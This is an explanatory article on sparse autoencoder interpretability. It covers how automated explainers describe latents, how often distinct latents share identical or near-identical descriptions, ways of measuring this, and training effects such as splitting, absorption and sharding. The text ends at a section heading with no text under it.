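# When Many Sparse Autoencoder Latents Share One Description

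## What does it mean for two latents to have colliding descriptions?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on a language model's internal activity to break that activity into parts a person can understand. While a language model processes text, it represents each token (a word or a piece of one) as a long list of numbers called an activation vector. The neurons behind those numbers are hard to interpret individually. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023), an early demonstration of the method from the AI company Anthropic, describes a single neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One proposed cause is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons.

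A sparse autoencoder tries to undo the mixing. It learns a large stock of directions and rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, give the standard pair of equations:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

The first line is the encoder, which takes an activation vector $x$ with $n$ entries and returns $f(x)$, a list of $M$ numbers, where $M$ is much larger than $n$. The function $\sigma$ keeps these numbers from going negative and sets most of them to zero. The second line is the decoder, which multiplies each number by its own column of the matrix $W_{dec}$ and adds up the results to get $\hat{x}$, an approximation of $x$. Training pushes $\hat{x}$ toward $x$ while penalizing too many nonzero entries in $f(x)$.

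Each of the $M$ units is a latent. A latent fires on a token when its entry in $f(x)$ is above zero. Its column of $W_{dec}$ is its decoder direction, the vector it adds to the reconstruction when it fires. The latents of one autoencoder make up a dictionary of size $M$. For Google's Gemma 3 models, McDougall and colleagues released dictionaries of roughly 16,000 to 1 million latents, with training targets of 10 to 150 latents firing at a time. They prefer "latent" to the more common "feature" because "feature" also refers to the concepts that the language model supposedly uses, which a latent may or may not match.

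### How a latent gets its description

After training, each latent has an index number but no human-readable description. Nobody can label a million latents by hand, so researchers use another language model to write the descriptions. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) built an open-source pipeline for this in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*.

They first ran 10 million tokens of text through the language model and recorded where each latent fired. For each latent, they then gave 40 excerpts, each 32 tokens long, to an explainer, the language model that writes the descriptions (here Llama 3.1 70B Instruct). Double angle brackets marked the tokens on which the latent fired, and a list after each excerpt showed how strongly it fired. They prompted the explainer for a concise statement of what the examples had in common. A million descriptions cost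 about $200. The explainer received only texts on which that latent fired, and no information about the rest of the dictionary.

Next, a second language model, the judge, tests the description. Paulo and colleagues treat a description as a classifier: someone who has only the description should be able to sort texts on which the latent fires from texts on which it does not. In detection, the judge reads a description and five shuffled excerpts and returns a 1 or a 0 for each whole excerpt. The prompt includes worked examples. One has a description about American football positions, "specifically the tight end position", and the answer key gives a 1 to an excerpt naming a tight end and a 0 to one about the months in *The Lord of the Rings*. (It also gives a 1 to an excerpt about tackles and a guard, which seems generous.)

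In fuzzing, each excerpt has some tokens already marked, and the judge decides whether the marks are in the right place. In a July 2024 blog post on an earlier version of the pipeline, the research group EleutherAI described drawing seven excerpts from each tenth of a latent's range of firing strength. The group marked five of them correctly and two on tokens where the latent did not fire.

A description can score well on fuzzing but poorly on detection. Paulo and colleagues found a latent whose description begins "Verbs that link a subject to additional information". It scored 0.9 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection, because it identifies the kind of token but is vague about the contexts in which that token matters. For one dictionary of 131,000 latents, the median scores were 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, compared with 0.51 for descriptions assigned at random. However, the detection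 test randomly samples the texts that don't activate the latent, and random texts seldom closely resemble those that do.

The finished descriptions usually go online. The main public site is Neuronpedia, an open-source platform where users can browse latents and the texts that activate them, or search more than 50 million latents and other vectors by the meaning of their descriptions. For someone browsing the site, the description works as the latent's name. A typical entry, for a latent in layer 9 of Llama 3.1 8B, starts with the description "instances of the word 'explain' and its variations". It also includes the name of the model that wrote the description, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, and a list of other latents with similar decoder directions.

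### Three kinds of collision

Names are useful when they pick something out, and these often do not. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, gives the problem a formal definition. Write $E(f)$ for the description of latent $f$. The collision cluster of $f$ is then the set of all latents with exactly that description:

$$C_E(f) = \{\,g : E(g) = E(f)\,\}$$

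A collision occurs when two or more latents have exactly the same description. This definition is easy to apply because a computer can count matching strings, but it covers only the simplest case. Three invented examples show what else can go wrong.

Two descriptions can collide by being identical strings. One latent fires on the names of months in dates of birth and another fires on them in court filings, but the explainer labels both "names of months".

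Two descriptions can collide when they are paraphrases of each other. One latent fires on "sorry" in customer-service emails and is described as "expressions of apology". Another fires on "unfortunately" in rejection letters and is described as "apologetic phrases". Counting identical descriptions would miss this collision, even though a reader can't tell from the wording which latent is which.

Two descriptions can be worded differently and still fail to separate their latents. Suppose one latent fires on the numbers in football scores and has the description "numerals reporting the result of a match", while another fires on the numbers in tennis scores and has the description "sports statistics, often in news articles". If a judge is given one text with "won 3–1" and another with "6–4, 6–2", each description fits both texts, so the judge has no basis for deciding which text belongs to which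 latent.

Finding paraphrases requires a measure of similarity in meaning and a cutoff, which is always partly arbitrary. The sports case is even harder to detect, because it requires a test with texts from both latents. The result of that test also depends on the judge, although even a very good judge cannot recover a distinction that neither description contains. So a count of identical strings gives a minimum for the number of collisions in a dictionary.

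Some pairs of published labels are close to paraphrases. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) call such cases "semantic collisions" in *SAEExplainer*, and list two latents from one Llama 3.1 8B dictionary whose decoder directions are far apart. Neuronpedia describes the first as "Technical terms related to web development and design" and the second as "Technical terms related to databases and software development". A much more informative description, from an explainer that He and colleagues trained themselves, ties the second latent to database seeding and migration code, particularly in Laravel, a web framework.

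### A description can be true and still not identify

In a collision, several units share one description. This is the reverse of polysemanticity, an older concern about neurons, in which one unit has several unrelated meanings. One neuron, for example, responds to both citations and Korean text. McCann calls collision and polysemanticity duals of each other.

Polysemanticity and colliding descriptions can each occur without the other. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, imagine a polysemantic latent that fires on mentions of Socrates and on mentions of Los Angeles. A description that covered both triggers would probably be unique in the dictionary. The two month-name latents each respond to one coherent thing, yet their descriptions collide. An autoencoder could therefore fully achieve its original purpose, one concept per latent, and still produce a dictionary full of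 duplicate labels.

Descriptions can collide even when they are accurate. "Names of months" is correct for both latents, but a reader can't use it to tell them apart. EleutherAI discussed a latent that fires on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word 'stop'" is correct for every text on which that latent fires. If the same dictionary had a second latent for the "stop" in "bus stop", the description would be correct for that one too, and a reader could not tell which one it was written for. In McCann's words, "Truthfulness is necessary but not sufficient for identification." The most extreme case in that paper is a set of 101 latents that all carry the label "plural nouns", which may be accurate for every one of them.

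Some collisions may be informative. If two latents have the same function, a shared description is accurate, and McCann allows that a model may represent one concept in several layers for a reason. Whether a shared description hides a difference depends on how different the latents are, which researchers can measure in more than one way.

### What makes two latents neighbors

A latent's neighbor is another latent in the same dictionary that is close to it by some stated measure. Three measures are common.

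*Decoder cosine similarity* compares decoder directions. For latents $i$ and $j$ it is

$$\cos(d_i, d_j) = \frac{d_i \cdot d_j}{\|d_i\|\,\|d_j\|}$$

which is 1 when the two directions are the same and 0 when they are perpendicular. It is cheap, because it needs only the autoencoder's weights and no text. For the same reason it carries no direct information about when the latents fire, as *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) points out.

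*Jaccard overlap* compares firing. Let $A_i$ be the set of tokens on which latent $i$ fires. The overlap is the number of tokens on which both latents fire, divided by the number on which at least one does:

$$J(i,j) = \frac{|A_i \cap A_j|}{|A_i \cup A_j|}$$

This measure needs a large sample of text and is hard to interpret for rare latents. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that sets of rare firings routinely have a low overlap by chance. Unequal frequency also caps the value. If one latent fires ten times as often as another, their Jaccard overlap cannot exceed 0.1, even when the rarer one never fires alone. *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024), a study of how latents group together, tries Jaccard and four other co-occurrence measures.

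*Description similarity* measures how similar two latents' descriptions are. An embedding model turns each description into a vector, and the score is the cosine between the two vectors. He et al. computed this score for 2,000 latents and compared the results with the decoder cosines.

The three measures can disagree because they measure different parts of the system. The encoder determines when a latent fires, and the decoder determines what it adds when it does. Zhang and Wang give an example from a dictionary of about 65,000 latents for the small language model Pythia-160M. Latent 41902 fires on the definite article "the", and latent 46571 fires on possessives such as "whose". Their decoder cosine is 0.74, so they are close neighbors by that measure. But in the sample, the first fired 316 times, the second 57 times, and both together only 7 times, so their Jaccard overlap is 7/366, or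 0.019. When Zhang and Wang added each decoder direction to the model's activations, the effects on the output were nearly the same. It would be reasonable for an explainer working from the firing texts to describe the two latents differently, but a user who adjusted the model's behavior with one or the other would see little difference.

In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) compared latents from pairs of autoencoders and proved that decoder cosine can be 1 while firing similarity is 0, or the reverse, even when both autoencoders reconstruct every activation perfectly. Their firing measure uses how strongly latents fire, while Jaccard uses only whether they fire, but the two measures agree at these extremes, where 0 means the latents never fire together and 1 means they always do.

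In practice the measures often agree. Leask and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), compared two small GPT-2 dictionaries, of 768 and 1,536 latents. Among pairs with a decoder cosine above 0.5, the coefficient of determination between decoder cosine and similarity of firing was 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect fit. Zhang and Wang studied a much wider range of autoencoders and found more exceptions. On average, 21.5% of the pairs with closely aligned decoders fired at largely separate positions. Decoder cosine therefore seems to give a reasonable first guess at which latents fire together, but their firing still needs to be measured directly.

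Description similarity is an even looser measure. It rises with decoder cosine, but Zhang and Wang report a rank correlation of only 0.42. The score compares the explainer's summaries, not the latents themselves, and a summary can omit the detail that separates two latents. The month-name latents never fire on the same token, so their Jaccard overlap is 0, yet their descriptions are identical. The score can also be high when the descriptions differ in a way that matters. An embedding model may well rate "the pronoun 'he'" and "the pronoun 'she'" as near-duplicates because they are close in wording and topic, although any competent judge could use them to tell two latents apart.

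To test whether a description separates a latent from its neighbors, one must first choose the neighbors. EleutherAI chose them by decoder cosine similarity, and McCann by Jaccard overlap. McCann expects different choices to produce different scores and conjectures, but has not tested, that the ranking would stay reasonably stable.

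## How often do distinct latents share a description?

The only sizable count so far comes from McCann and covers descriptions that people wrote, released with *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025). That paper presents a method for finding the latents behind a particular behavior of a language model. The latents come from two models, Google's Gemma 2 2B and the much smaller Pythia 70M. For each latent, an annotator wrote a few words about what it fires on or what it leads the model to predict next.

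McCann grouped 722 latents by their descriptions and found 235 distinct strings. Of these latents, 593 (82.1%) share their string with at least one other latent, and 291 (40.3%) share it with at least nine others. The remaining 129 latents each have a unique description. The most common string is "plural nouns", with 101 latents, followed by "plural animate nouns" with 36 and "promotes singular verbs" with 25. The 20 most common strings cover half of the corpus.

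### Measuring collisions in bits

The share of colliding latents counts a latent in a cluster of 2 the same as one in a cluster of 101, although it is much harder for a reader to identify the right latent among 101 candidates. McCann's other measure, descriptive resolution, accounts for cluster size. It is the number of bits that a description gives about which latent it belongs to, where one bit halves a set of equally likely candidates.

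Suppose someone picks a latent $F$ at random from $N$ latents and reveals only its description $A$. If $n_a$ latents carry the description $a$, the resolution is

$$I(F;A) = \log_2 N - \sum_a \frac{n_a}{N}\,\log_2 n_a$$

The first term is the number of bits needed to identify one latent among $N$. The sum is the residual entropy, the average number of bits still needed after reading the description. A latent with a unique description adds nothing to the sum, because $\log_2 1 = 0$.

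Take eight latents whose descriptions form clusters of 4, 2, 1 and 1. Singling out one latent from eight takes 3 bits. Half of the time, the random latent belongs to the cluster of four, and the reader still needs 2 bits to choose among its members. A quarter of the time it belongs to the pair, which leaves 1 bit missing. Otherwise the description is unique and nothing is missing. The residual entropy is therefore

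$$\tfrac{4}{8}\cdot 2 + \tfrac{2}{8}\cdot 1 + \tfrac{1}{8}\cdot 0 + \tfrac{1}{8}\cdot 0 = 1.25 \text{ bits}$$

and the resolution is 3 − 1.25 = 1.75 bits.

Identifying one of the corpus's 722 latents takes 9.50 bits. The descriptions supply 6.65 bits, or 70%, which leaves as much uncertainty as a choice among about seven equally likely latents. Of the 2.85 missing bits, 1.62 would be missing even if the 235 distinct descriptions were spread evenly across the latents. The other 1.23 are missing because the annotators used some descriptions far more than others.

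Because bits are logarithmic, a resolution of 70% can leave a reader with a much lower chance of identifying the right latent. A reader who sees a description and has to name the latent can do no better than guess at random within the cluster, which succeeds one time in $n$ for a cluster of $n$ latents. Repeating this for every latent in a cluster gives one correct guess on average, whatever the cluster's size. With 235 clusters, the reader would be right about 235 times out of 722, or 32.5%.

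The percentage also makes large dictionaries look better than they are. If a million latents fell into clusters of seven, the descriptions would resolve 86% of the maximum, but each description would still fit seven latents. Residual entropy is a better basis for comparing dictionaries of different sizes. Neither number depends on what the descriptions mean, so useless descriptions, such as a different random word for each latent, would achieve perfect resolution.

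### Two averages for the same clusters

McCann reports a mean cluster size of 3.07. This is 722 divided by 235, so it is an average over strings, and each of the 129 one-latent strings counts as much as "plural nouns". Someone who starts from a latent and looks up its description is in a different position, because large clusters contain more latents and so come up more often. (In the same way, a university can have small classes on average while most of its students sit in large ones.)

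The average over latents weights each cluster by its size:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_a n_a^2$$

A randomly chosen latent belongs to a cluster of about 22 on average, seven times the headline average over strings. The fifteen largest clusters, whose sizes McCann lists, contribute 20.2 to this average, and "plural nouns" alone contributes 14.1. The remaining clusters have between one and eight latents each, which puts the total between 21.5 and 22.1. Because "plural nouns" has so much influence on it, this average is a poor guide to the typical case, but the average over strings poorly reflects what users encounter.

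| Measure | Eight-latent example | McCann's corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct strings | 4 | 235 |
| Latents that share a string | 75% | 82.1% |
| Mean cluster size, over strings | 2 | 3.07 |
| Mean cluster size, over latents | 2.75 | about 22 |
| Best accuracy in naming the latent | 50% | 32.5% |
| Residual entropy | 1.25 bits | 2.85 bits |
| Descriptive resolution | 1.75 of 3 bits | 6.65 of 9.50 bits |

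Most of McCann's figures are consistent with each other, but the corpus size is not. McCann gives 470 latents for Gemma and 277 for Pythia, which sum to 747. Removing the one duplicated entry McCann mentions should leave 746, but the paper reports on 722 and does not account for the other 24. Including them couldn't change the share of colliding latents much. It would fall to 79% if all 24 had unique descriptions, and rise to 86% if each matched a description that is now unique.

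### How far the corpus generalizes

The annotated latents come from *Sparse Feature Circuits*, which selects latents that affect a model's answers on particular tasks. Its main tests are subject-verb agreement tasks, such as continuing a sentence with "is" or "are", so many of the selected latents have to do with singular and plural. Thirteen of the fifteen most common strings in the corpus mention one or the other, and these thirteen cover 307 latents, or 43% of the corpus. A random sample from a dictionary would be far more varied and would presumably contain fewer repeats.

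The purpose of the descriptions also affects how often latents share them. Marks and colleagues annotated latents and then grouped them by function to explain a circuit, the network of latents that produces a behavior. Shared descriptions are convenient for that purpose. An annotator asked to give every latent a distinct name might well have written longer descriptions.

The corpus contains some of the missing detail in an optional notes column. Several latents under "plural nouns", for example, have notes such as "algebra contexts" and "scientific contexts". McCann found notes for only 70 latents, 39 of them with hedging words such as "mostly" or "except". Even if every note made its latent unique and also left one other latent with a unique description, 453 latents (63%) would still share a description.

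McCann pools latents from two models and many layers when counting collisions. Latents in different layers are distinct, as McCann argues, but a user normally knows which model and layer a latent comes from and can tell them apart that way. Collisions therefore matter most within one dictionary.

Pooling the two models has little effect on the residual entropy. McCann reports resolution as 61.8% of the maximum for Gemma and 80.9% for Pythia, which implies residual entropies of 3.39 and 1.55 bits, or 2.71 bits averaged over all the latents. Pooling raises this to 2.85 bits, a difference of about 0.14. The difference could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.2, depending on which model the unexplained missing latents come from. Most shared strings must therefore belong mainly to one model.

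Mixing layers matters more. An exact count within each dictionary would require the raw annotations, but we can calculate a minimum from McCann's table of the fifteen largest clusters. For each description, the table lists the number of sites where the latents occur, where a site is a layer combined with a component such as the attention output. The 101 "plural nouns" latents span 18 sites. At most 17 of them could be alone at their site, with the rest all at the eighteenth, so at least 84 share both a site and a description with another latent.

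Applying the same reasoning to all fifteen strings gives at least 239 colliding latents, or 33% of the corpus. This assumes that each site corresponds to one dictionary. If every site on the list existed in both models, there could be twice as many dictionaries, and the minimum would fall to 142 latents, or 20%. That second assumption is very pessimistic, because the same string rarely seems to appear in both models. Both minimums also leave out the smaller clusters and assume the arrangement of latents that produces the fewest collisions, so the true rate within dictionaries is probably higher, though it can't exceed 82.1%.

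Pooling latents across layers clearly doesn't explain every collision. Ten latents described as "she" are all at one site, and so are nine described as "he". The latents in each group may still do the same job, since a dictionary may contain redundant latents.

The rate could also be higher in a complete dictionary, because a sample that includes only some of the latents sharing a description misses many collisions. If every description in a dictionary of 65,536 latents belonged to exactly ten of them, all the latents would collide, but only about one in ten latents in a random sample of 722 would have a partner in the sample. The choice of topics in McCann's corpus raises the collision rate and the small number of latents lowers it, and there is no good way to tell which effect is larger.

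### Do machine-written descriptions collide more?

McCann argues that human annotations give a lower bound, because the annotators were experts with unlimited time and full access to the data, while an automated explainer sees fewer examples and has a tight budget. McCann adds that automated pipelines select for descriptions that score well, and that the usual scores do not penalize collisions. These are reasonable grounds for suspecting that machine-written descriptions collide more often, but McCann did not measure any and lists this as a limitation.

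The argument about scores is the weakest of these. It applies when developers use a score to choose between candidate descriptions or to train an explainer. In Paulo and colleagues' pipeline, the judge scores a finished description, so the score doesn't affect the wording.

Length is a bigger problem for the claim. The human descriptions average 2.98 words, and 73% of them have three words or fewer. McCann considers this length typical of automated pipelines too, but published examples are often longer. On Neuronpedia, GPT-4o-mini described one Gemma 2 2B latent as "the plural form of nouns". It described a latent in Neuronpedia's Pythia 70M collection as "references to plural forms of nouns" and one in GPT-2 Small as "plural nouns and their variations". The annotators of the human corpus might have written "plural nouns" for all three. A count of identical strings would find no collision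 among GPT-4o-mini's descriptions, even if the three latents were in the same dictionary.

Newer explainers can write descriptions as short as people's. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which now writes Neuronpedia's descriptions by default, labeled a latent in a Gemma 3 27B dictionary "subject-verb agreement". Hundreds of latents in a dictionary that size could plausibly get the same label. How often latents share a description may therefore depend heavily on the explainer and its prompt.

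An older experiment gives some idea of how much length matters. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020) describes neurons in an image classifier and in a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. It uses logical formulas, such as "pillow OR (bed AND bedroom)", which a search procedure fits to each neuron's firing. When each formula could contain only one concept, 42% of the distinct formulas for the image classifier described a single neuron, and the average formula described 2.61. "Pool table" described 15. About 84% of the neurons therefore shared a formula with another neuron, which is close to McCann's 82.1%.

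Allowing longer descriptions of the same neurons made duplicate descriptions less common. With up to three concepts per formula, the share of neurons with a duplicate fell to about 6% in one model and from 88% to 28% in the sentence model. With ten concepts, neither model had any duplicates.

The exact rates probably won't carry over to latents, because they were measured on neurons and because formulas don't have the stock phrases that language models tend to repeat. A unique formula may also be uninformative. In the three-concept condition, three neurons had "sink OR toilet OR bathtub" and two others had "sink OR toilet OR countertop". Exact matching puts these in separate clusters, though a reader would have trouble telling from the formulas which neuron would respond to a given bathroom. Longer descriptions reduce exact collisions, but they may be much less effective at reducing paraphrases.

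Machine-written near-duplicate descriptions occur within a single dictionary. In *Follow the Features*, Swift and Psounis (2026) used a Gemma Scope 2 dictionary of 65,536 latents to select training data for language models. They ranked the latents by importance and looked up the top four on Neuronpedia. Three had descriptions, including "numbers after quotes" for latent 480 and "quotation marks followed by numbers" for latent 1067. Perhaps one fires on the number and the other on the quotation mark, but both descriptions fit the same texts. Swift and Psounis also noticed that the strongest examples for latent 480 included spaces before numbers and the apostrophe in "Let's", so its description may be wrong.

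Errors like this complicate any count of shared descriptions, because a wrong description can easily be unique. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *SAEVerbalizer* that Neuronpedia's descriptions vary substantially in reliability. Before training a model on them, they had a language model screen each one for how specific it was and how well the latent's strongest examples supported it. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) reports that 92% of 60 sampled descriptions by Claude Sonnet 4.5 fit the latent's strongest examples at least partly. But if many of a dictionary's descriptions are inaccurate, a low collision rate could partly be due to descriptions being wrong in different ways.

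### Counting collisions in a machine-labeled dictionary

No one appears to have published a collision rate for a complete machine-labeled dictionary, including those from Neuronpedia, Google's Gemma Scope releases and Llama Scope, a similar set of dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B. Zhang and Wang came fairly close when they embedded machine-written descriptions and measured the similarity between them. They did this to check whether similar decoder directions have similar descriptions, not to count near-duplicates.

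Counting identical strings would be easy. Gemma Scope descriptions are available as structured files that list each latent's model, layer, index number, description and explainer. A short script could group the latents by description and compute all the measures in the table above. The main work is in deciding what to include:

- The count should cover one dictionary and one explainer, since different explainers may phrase the same thing differently.
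- It should ignore differences in capitalization, spacing and final punctuation.
- Latents without a description need a separate count, or the blanks will form one enormous cluster.
- The researcher should save a dated copy of the descriptions. As *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* notes, Neuronpedia can change its descriptions and provides no version number or timestamp for them.

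Near-duplicates require more judgment. One approach is to find each description's closest match in the dictionary by description similarity, and count a collision if the similarity reaches a threshold $\tau$. With $e_i$ as the embedding vector of description $i$, the collision rate is

$$c(\tau) = \frac{1}{N}\,\Big|\Big\{\,i : \max_{j \neq i} \cos(e_i, e_j) \geq \tau \Big\}\Big|$$

where the vertical bars mean the number of latents in the set. At a threshold of 1, this is essentially the exact-match rate. Lowering the threshold can only raise it.

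The collision rate can depend heavily on the choice of threshold. In an invented example, eight descriptions are all worded differently, and their similarities to their closest matches are 0.97, 0.97, 0.88, 0.88, 0.81, 0.74, 0.52 and 0.35. The exact-match rate is zero, but the collision rate is 25% with a threshold of 0.95, 50% with 0.85 and 75% with 0.70. A researcher could report almost any of these rates in good faith, so a curve showing the collision rate at every threshold is more informative than a single rate.

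Similarity scores for unrelated descriptions show roughly which thresholds are too low to be meaningful. In *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs* (2025), a description about the substring "St" and one about the name "Robert" have a text similarity of 0.29. Three other mismatched pairs score between 0.16 and 0.25. A threshold near that range would count nearly everything as a collision. These values depend on the embedding model, so each study needs its own set of unrelated pairs.

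Someone has to read examples to choose a particular threshold. *A bottom-up taxonomy of student discourse with a Socratic AI physics tutor* (2026) offers a usable procedure, which its researchers used to merge labels with the same meaning from a set of 833 short labels. They embedded the labels and repeatedly joined the two groups with the smallest average distance between their members, where distance is 1 minus cosine similarity. They tried stopping distances from 0.20 to 0.60, read through the resulting groups, and chose 0.40, the largest value at which at least 90% of the groups they inspected were coherent (47 of 50). Larger values began to merge distinct labels, and smaller ones left obvious paraphrases separate.

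Joining descriptions into groups also puts every latent in exactly one cluster, which descriptive resolution requires. Pairwise similarity does not guarantee this, because "months" may be close to "dates" and "dates" close to "deadlines" without "months" being close to "deadlines". Averaging over the members of a group makes such chains less likely to join unrelated descriptions.

No distance threshold will group every label correctly. *When Models Disagree* (2026) clustered 150 labels for public comments on a policy and got 52 groups at a distance of 0.4. Some labels with the same meaning stayed separate because they had few words in common. Merging these by hand reduced the total to 34. One cluster wrongly put "healthy food access" and "reduced food access" together, though they came from people on different sides of the issue.

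McCann's list has good candidates for both kinds of error. "Promotes plural verbs", "predicts plural verbs" and "promotes plural verb forms" seem to mean the same thing. Merging them would create a cluster of 41 latents and raise the residual entropy from 2.85 to 2.94 bits. The share of colliding latents would stay at 82.1%, since all 41 already have an exact match. That share is therefore a poor measure of the effect of merging paraphrases when most latents already collide. "Plural animate nouns" and "plural inanimate nouns" describe opposite categories but differ by only two letters, so a threshold loose enough to merge the paraphrases could easily merge these too.

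The rate of close matches also depends on the size of the dictionary. Each description has about a million others it could match in a dictionary of a million latents, compared with about 16,000 in a small one, so the rate at any fixed threshold tends to rise with size even if the explainer is equally specific in both cases. This increase reflects a real difference for users, who face more confusable descriptions in the larger dictionary. But to test whether one explainer writes more distinctive descriptions than another, a researcher should have both describe the same latents, or at least compare random samples of equal size.

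## Why do distinct latents end up with the same description?

Latents can share a description because they are near-copies of each other, or because the explainer left out what distinguishes them. Better descriptions can only help in the second case. If two latents fire on the same texts and change the model's output in the same way, any accurate description of one also fits the other, so the only remedy is to merge them or train a different dictionary.

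Many collisions probably have both causes. Training produces groups of very similar latents, and labeling then omits the small differences between them.

### How a dictionary fills up with similar latents

The training objective rewards an autoencoder for reconstructing activations accurately with few latents, but doesn't measure how easy the latents are to tell apart. Researchers have named three patterns that can make them hard to distinguish: splitting, absorption and sharding.

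In splitting, a single latent in a small dictionary corresponds to two or more latents in a larger one. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found strong evidence of splitting in the Gemma Scope dictionaries among latents that track a word's first letter. They trained a simple classifier to predict the first letter from a small number of latents, then measured how much adding one more latent improved its accuracy. Adding a second latent made little difference for N but raised accuracy sharply for L, which suggests that two latents track L. An explainer could reasonably describe both as "words starting with L".

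Absorption involves a general latent and a more specific one. Suppose a dictionary has one latent for words starting with L and another for the word "lion". Both should fire on "lion". But the autoencoder can use one fewer active latent if the "lion" latent's decoder direction also includes the part that means "starts with L". The general latent then stops firing on "lion", and the reconstruction is just as good. Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in wider and sparser dictionaries.

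Absorption makes it harder to describe the general latent accurately. Its full description would be "words starting with L, except 'lion'", perhaps with many more exceptions. The explainer receives only texts on which the latent fires, so it has no evidence of the exceptions. It will probably write "words starting with L", which also fits every text on which the "lion" latent fires.

Sharding is Zhang and Wang's term for latents that have nearly the same decoder direction but fire in different contexts. In their hypothetical example, a dictionary has several latents for color instead of one. Each fires only when a color appears together with something else, such as gendered language or a particular sentence structure. An explainer that described only the color would give them all the same description.

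Zhang and Wang also explain why training doesn't remove these shards. If two latents had the same encoder weights, they would always fire together. A single latent whose decoder direction was the sum of theirs could replace them, giving the same reconstruction with one fewer latent active. The sparsity penalty therefore discourages duplicate encoders, but not duplicate decoder directions, because shards fire on different tokens and each token still needs only one of them. Sharding can also make an autoencoder look healthier, since it uses latents that might otherwise never fire.

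Sharding describes how latents within one dictionary relate to each other. It is closely related to splitting, which describes how a large dictionary relates to a smaller one. In an idealized model by Suvorikova and colleagues, a latent splits into several replacements that keep its decoder direction and divide its firing between them. If it splits into four equal parts, each part has a firing similarity of 0.5 to the original and 0 to the other parts, so the parts are shards of each other.

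### How often similar latents fire together

Zhang and Wang evaluated more than 600 autoencoders, mostly for small language models. The rank correlation of 0.42 between decoder cosine and description similarity comes from 95,206 pairs of latents in 136 of these autoencoders. The correlation was positive within 130 of the 136, so the result is not due to a few unusual autoencoders.

Similar decoder directions therefore make similar descriptions more likely, but decoder cosine accounts for only about 18% of the variation in the ranking (0.42² ≈ 0.18). The rest presumably comes from differences in firing, the explainer's choice of words and noise in the similarity score.

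They also measured how much each pair's firing overlapped. They counted two latents as firing on the same tokens if each fired on at least 80% of the other's tokens, and on different tokens if their Jaccard overlap was at most 0.1 and neither fired on more than 20% of the other's tokens. For comparison, they used pairs from the same autoencoders with low decoder cosine similarity and similar firing frequencies. The percentages are averages over autoencoders.

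| How the two latents fire | Decoder cosine of 0.7 or more | Decoder cosine below 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly on the same tokens | 29.9% | 2.1% |
| One mostly within the other | 15.3% | 1.2% |
| Mostly on different tokens | 21.5% | 80.0% |
| Partial overlap | 33.3% | 16.7% |

In 29.9% of aligned pairs, the two latents fire mostly on the same tokens, so it would be hard to separate them with any description of those texts. In 15.3%, one latent fires mostly within the other's range. This is compatible with absorption but doesn't prove it, because absorption also requires the general latent not to fire on cases it should cover.

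The 21.5% that fire on different tokens are the best candidates for sharding. But separate firing is weak evidence by itself, because 80% of the pairs with low decoder cosine also fire separately. When Zhang and Wang also required dissimilar encoder weights, only about 3% of the decoder-aligned pairs qualified.

To check whether the separate contexts were meaningful, they gave GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, up to eight texts for each latent in these pairs without saying how they had chosen the pairs. For 15.8% of the pairs, the model twice identified the two latents as distinct members of a common category. It had too little evidence to judge 51.4% of the pairs, so the 15.8% is about a third of those it could judge. In a smaller comparison, the rate was 13.3% for aligned pairs and 3.3% for pairs with low decoder cosine.

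One of these pairs shows how a collision could arise. In a small dictionary for Pythia-160M, latent 2081 fires on "they" and latent 3844 fires on "he" and "she". Their decoder cosine is 0.76, and they never fired together in the sample. An explainer could easily give both latents the description "third-person pronouns", which is accurate for each.

Near-copies are also most common among the latents that matter most in reconstruction. Zhang and Wang ranked latents by their average share of the total activation. In the median autoencoder, latents in the top quarter had 1.64 times as many near-copies (latents with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7) as the average active latent. Researchers who study the most active latents in a text are therefore more likely to find latents with near-copies than if they picked latents at random.

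### Two latents with the same effect

Zhang and Wang studied only one case of sharding in detail, the two determiner latents from earlier (41902 for "the" and 46571 for possessives such as "whose"). Their decoder directions are similar, but they rarely fire together (Jaccard overlap 0.019), and their encoder weights have a cosine similarity of only 0.21.

To compare the latents' effects, the researchers wrote 20 short prompts that stop just before a noun, such as "The campaign's central" and "Her stated". They discarded two prompts on which latent 46571 was already firing. In each of the other 18, they added one decoder direction to the activation at the last token, using the same length for both latents. They then recorded the change in the model's score for "aim" as the next word. (This score is a logit, which the model converts into a probability.)

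Latent 41902's direction raised the score by 0.556 on average, with increases in 15 of the 18 prompts. Latent 46571's direction raised it by 0.611 on average, with increases in 16. The researchers treated each latent's 18 changes as a vector, and the two vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.943. They also tested two control latents that fired about as often but had very different decoder directions. The determiner latents' average effect was 0.472 higher than the controls' (95% confidence interval 0.347 to 0.597).

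The cosine of 0.943 is weaker evidence than it looks because it concerns the score of one word, which Zhang and Wang picked after an exploratory search, rather than the model's whole output. Two lists of mostly positive numbers also tend to have a high cosine even when they go up and down on different prompts. For example, if both lists had an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, their cosine would be about 0.8 even if they were uncorrelated. The comparison with the controls is better evidence that the two directions have a similar effect. That effect may be fairly general, since both "the" and "whose" usually come before a noun phrase.

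An explainer could describe both latents as "determiners", which would be accurate and fit their similar effect. But a reader could not tell from this label that the latents fire on different words.

### What is in the "plural nouns" cluster?

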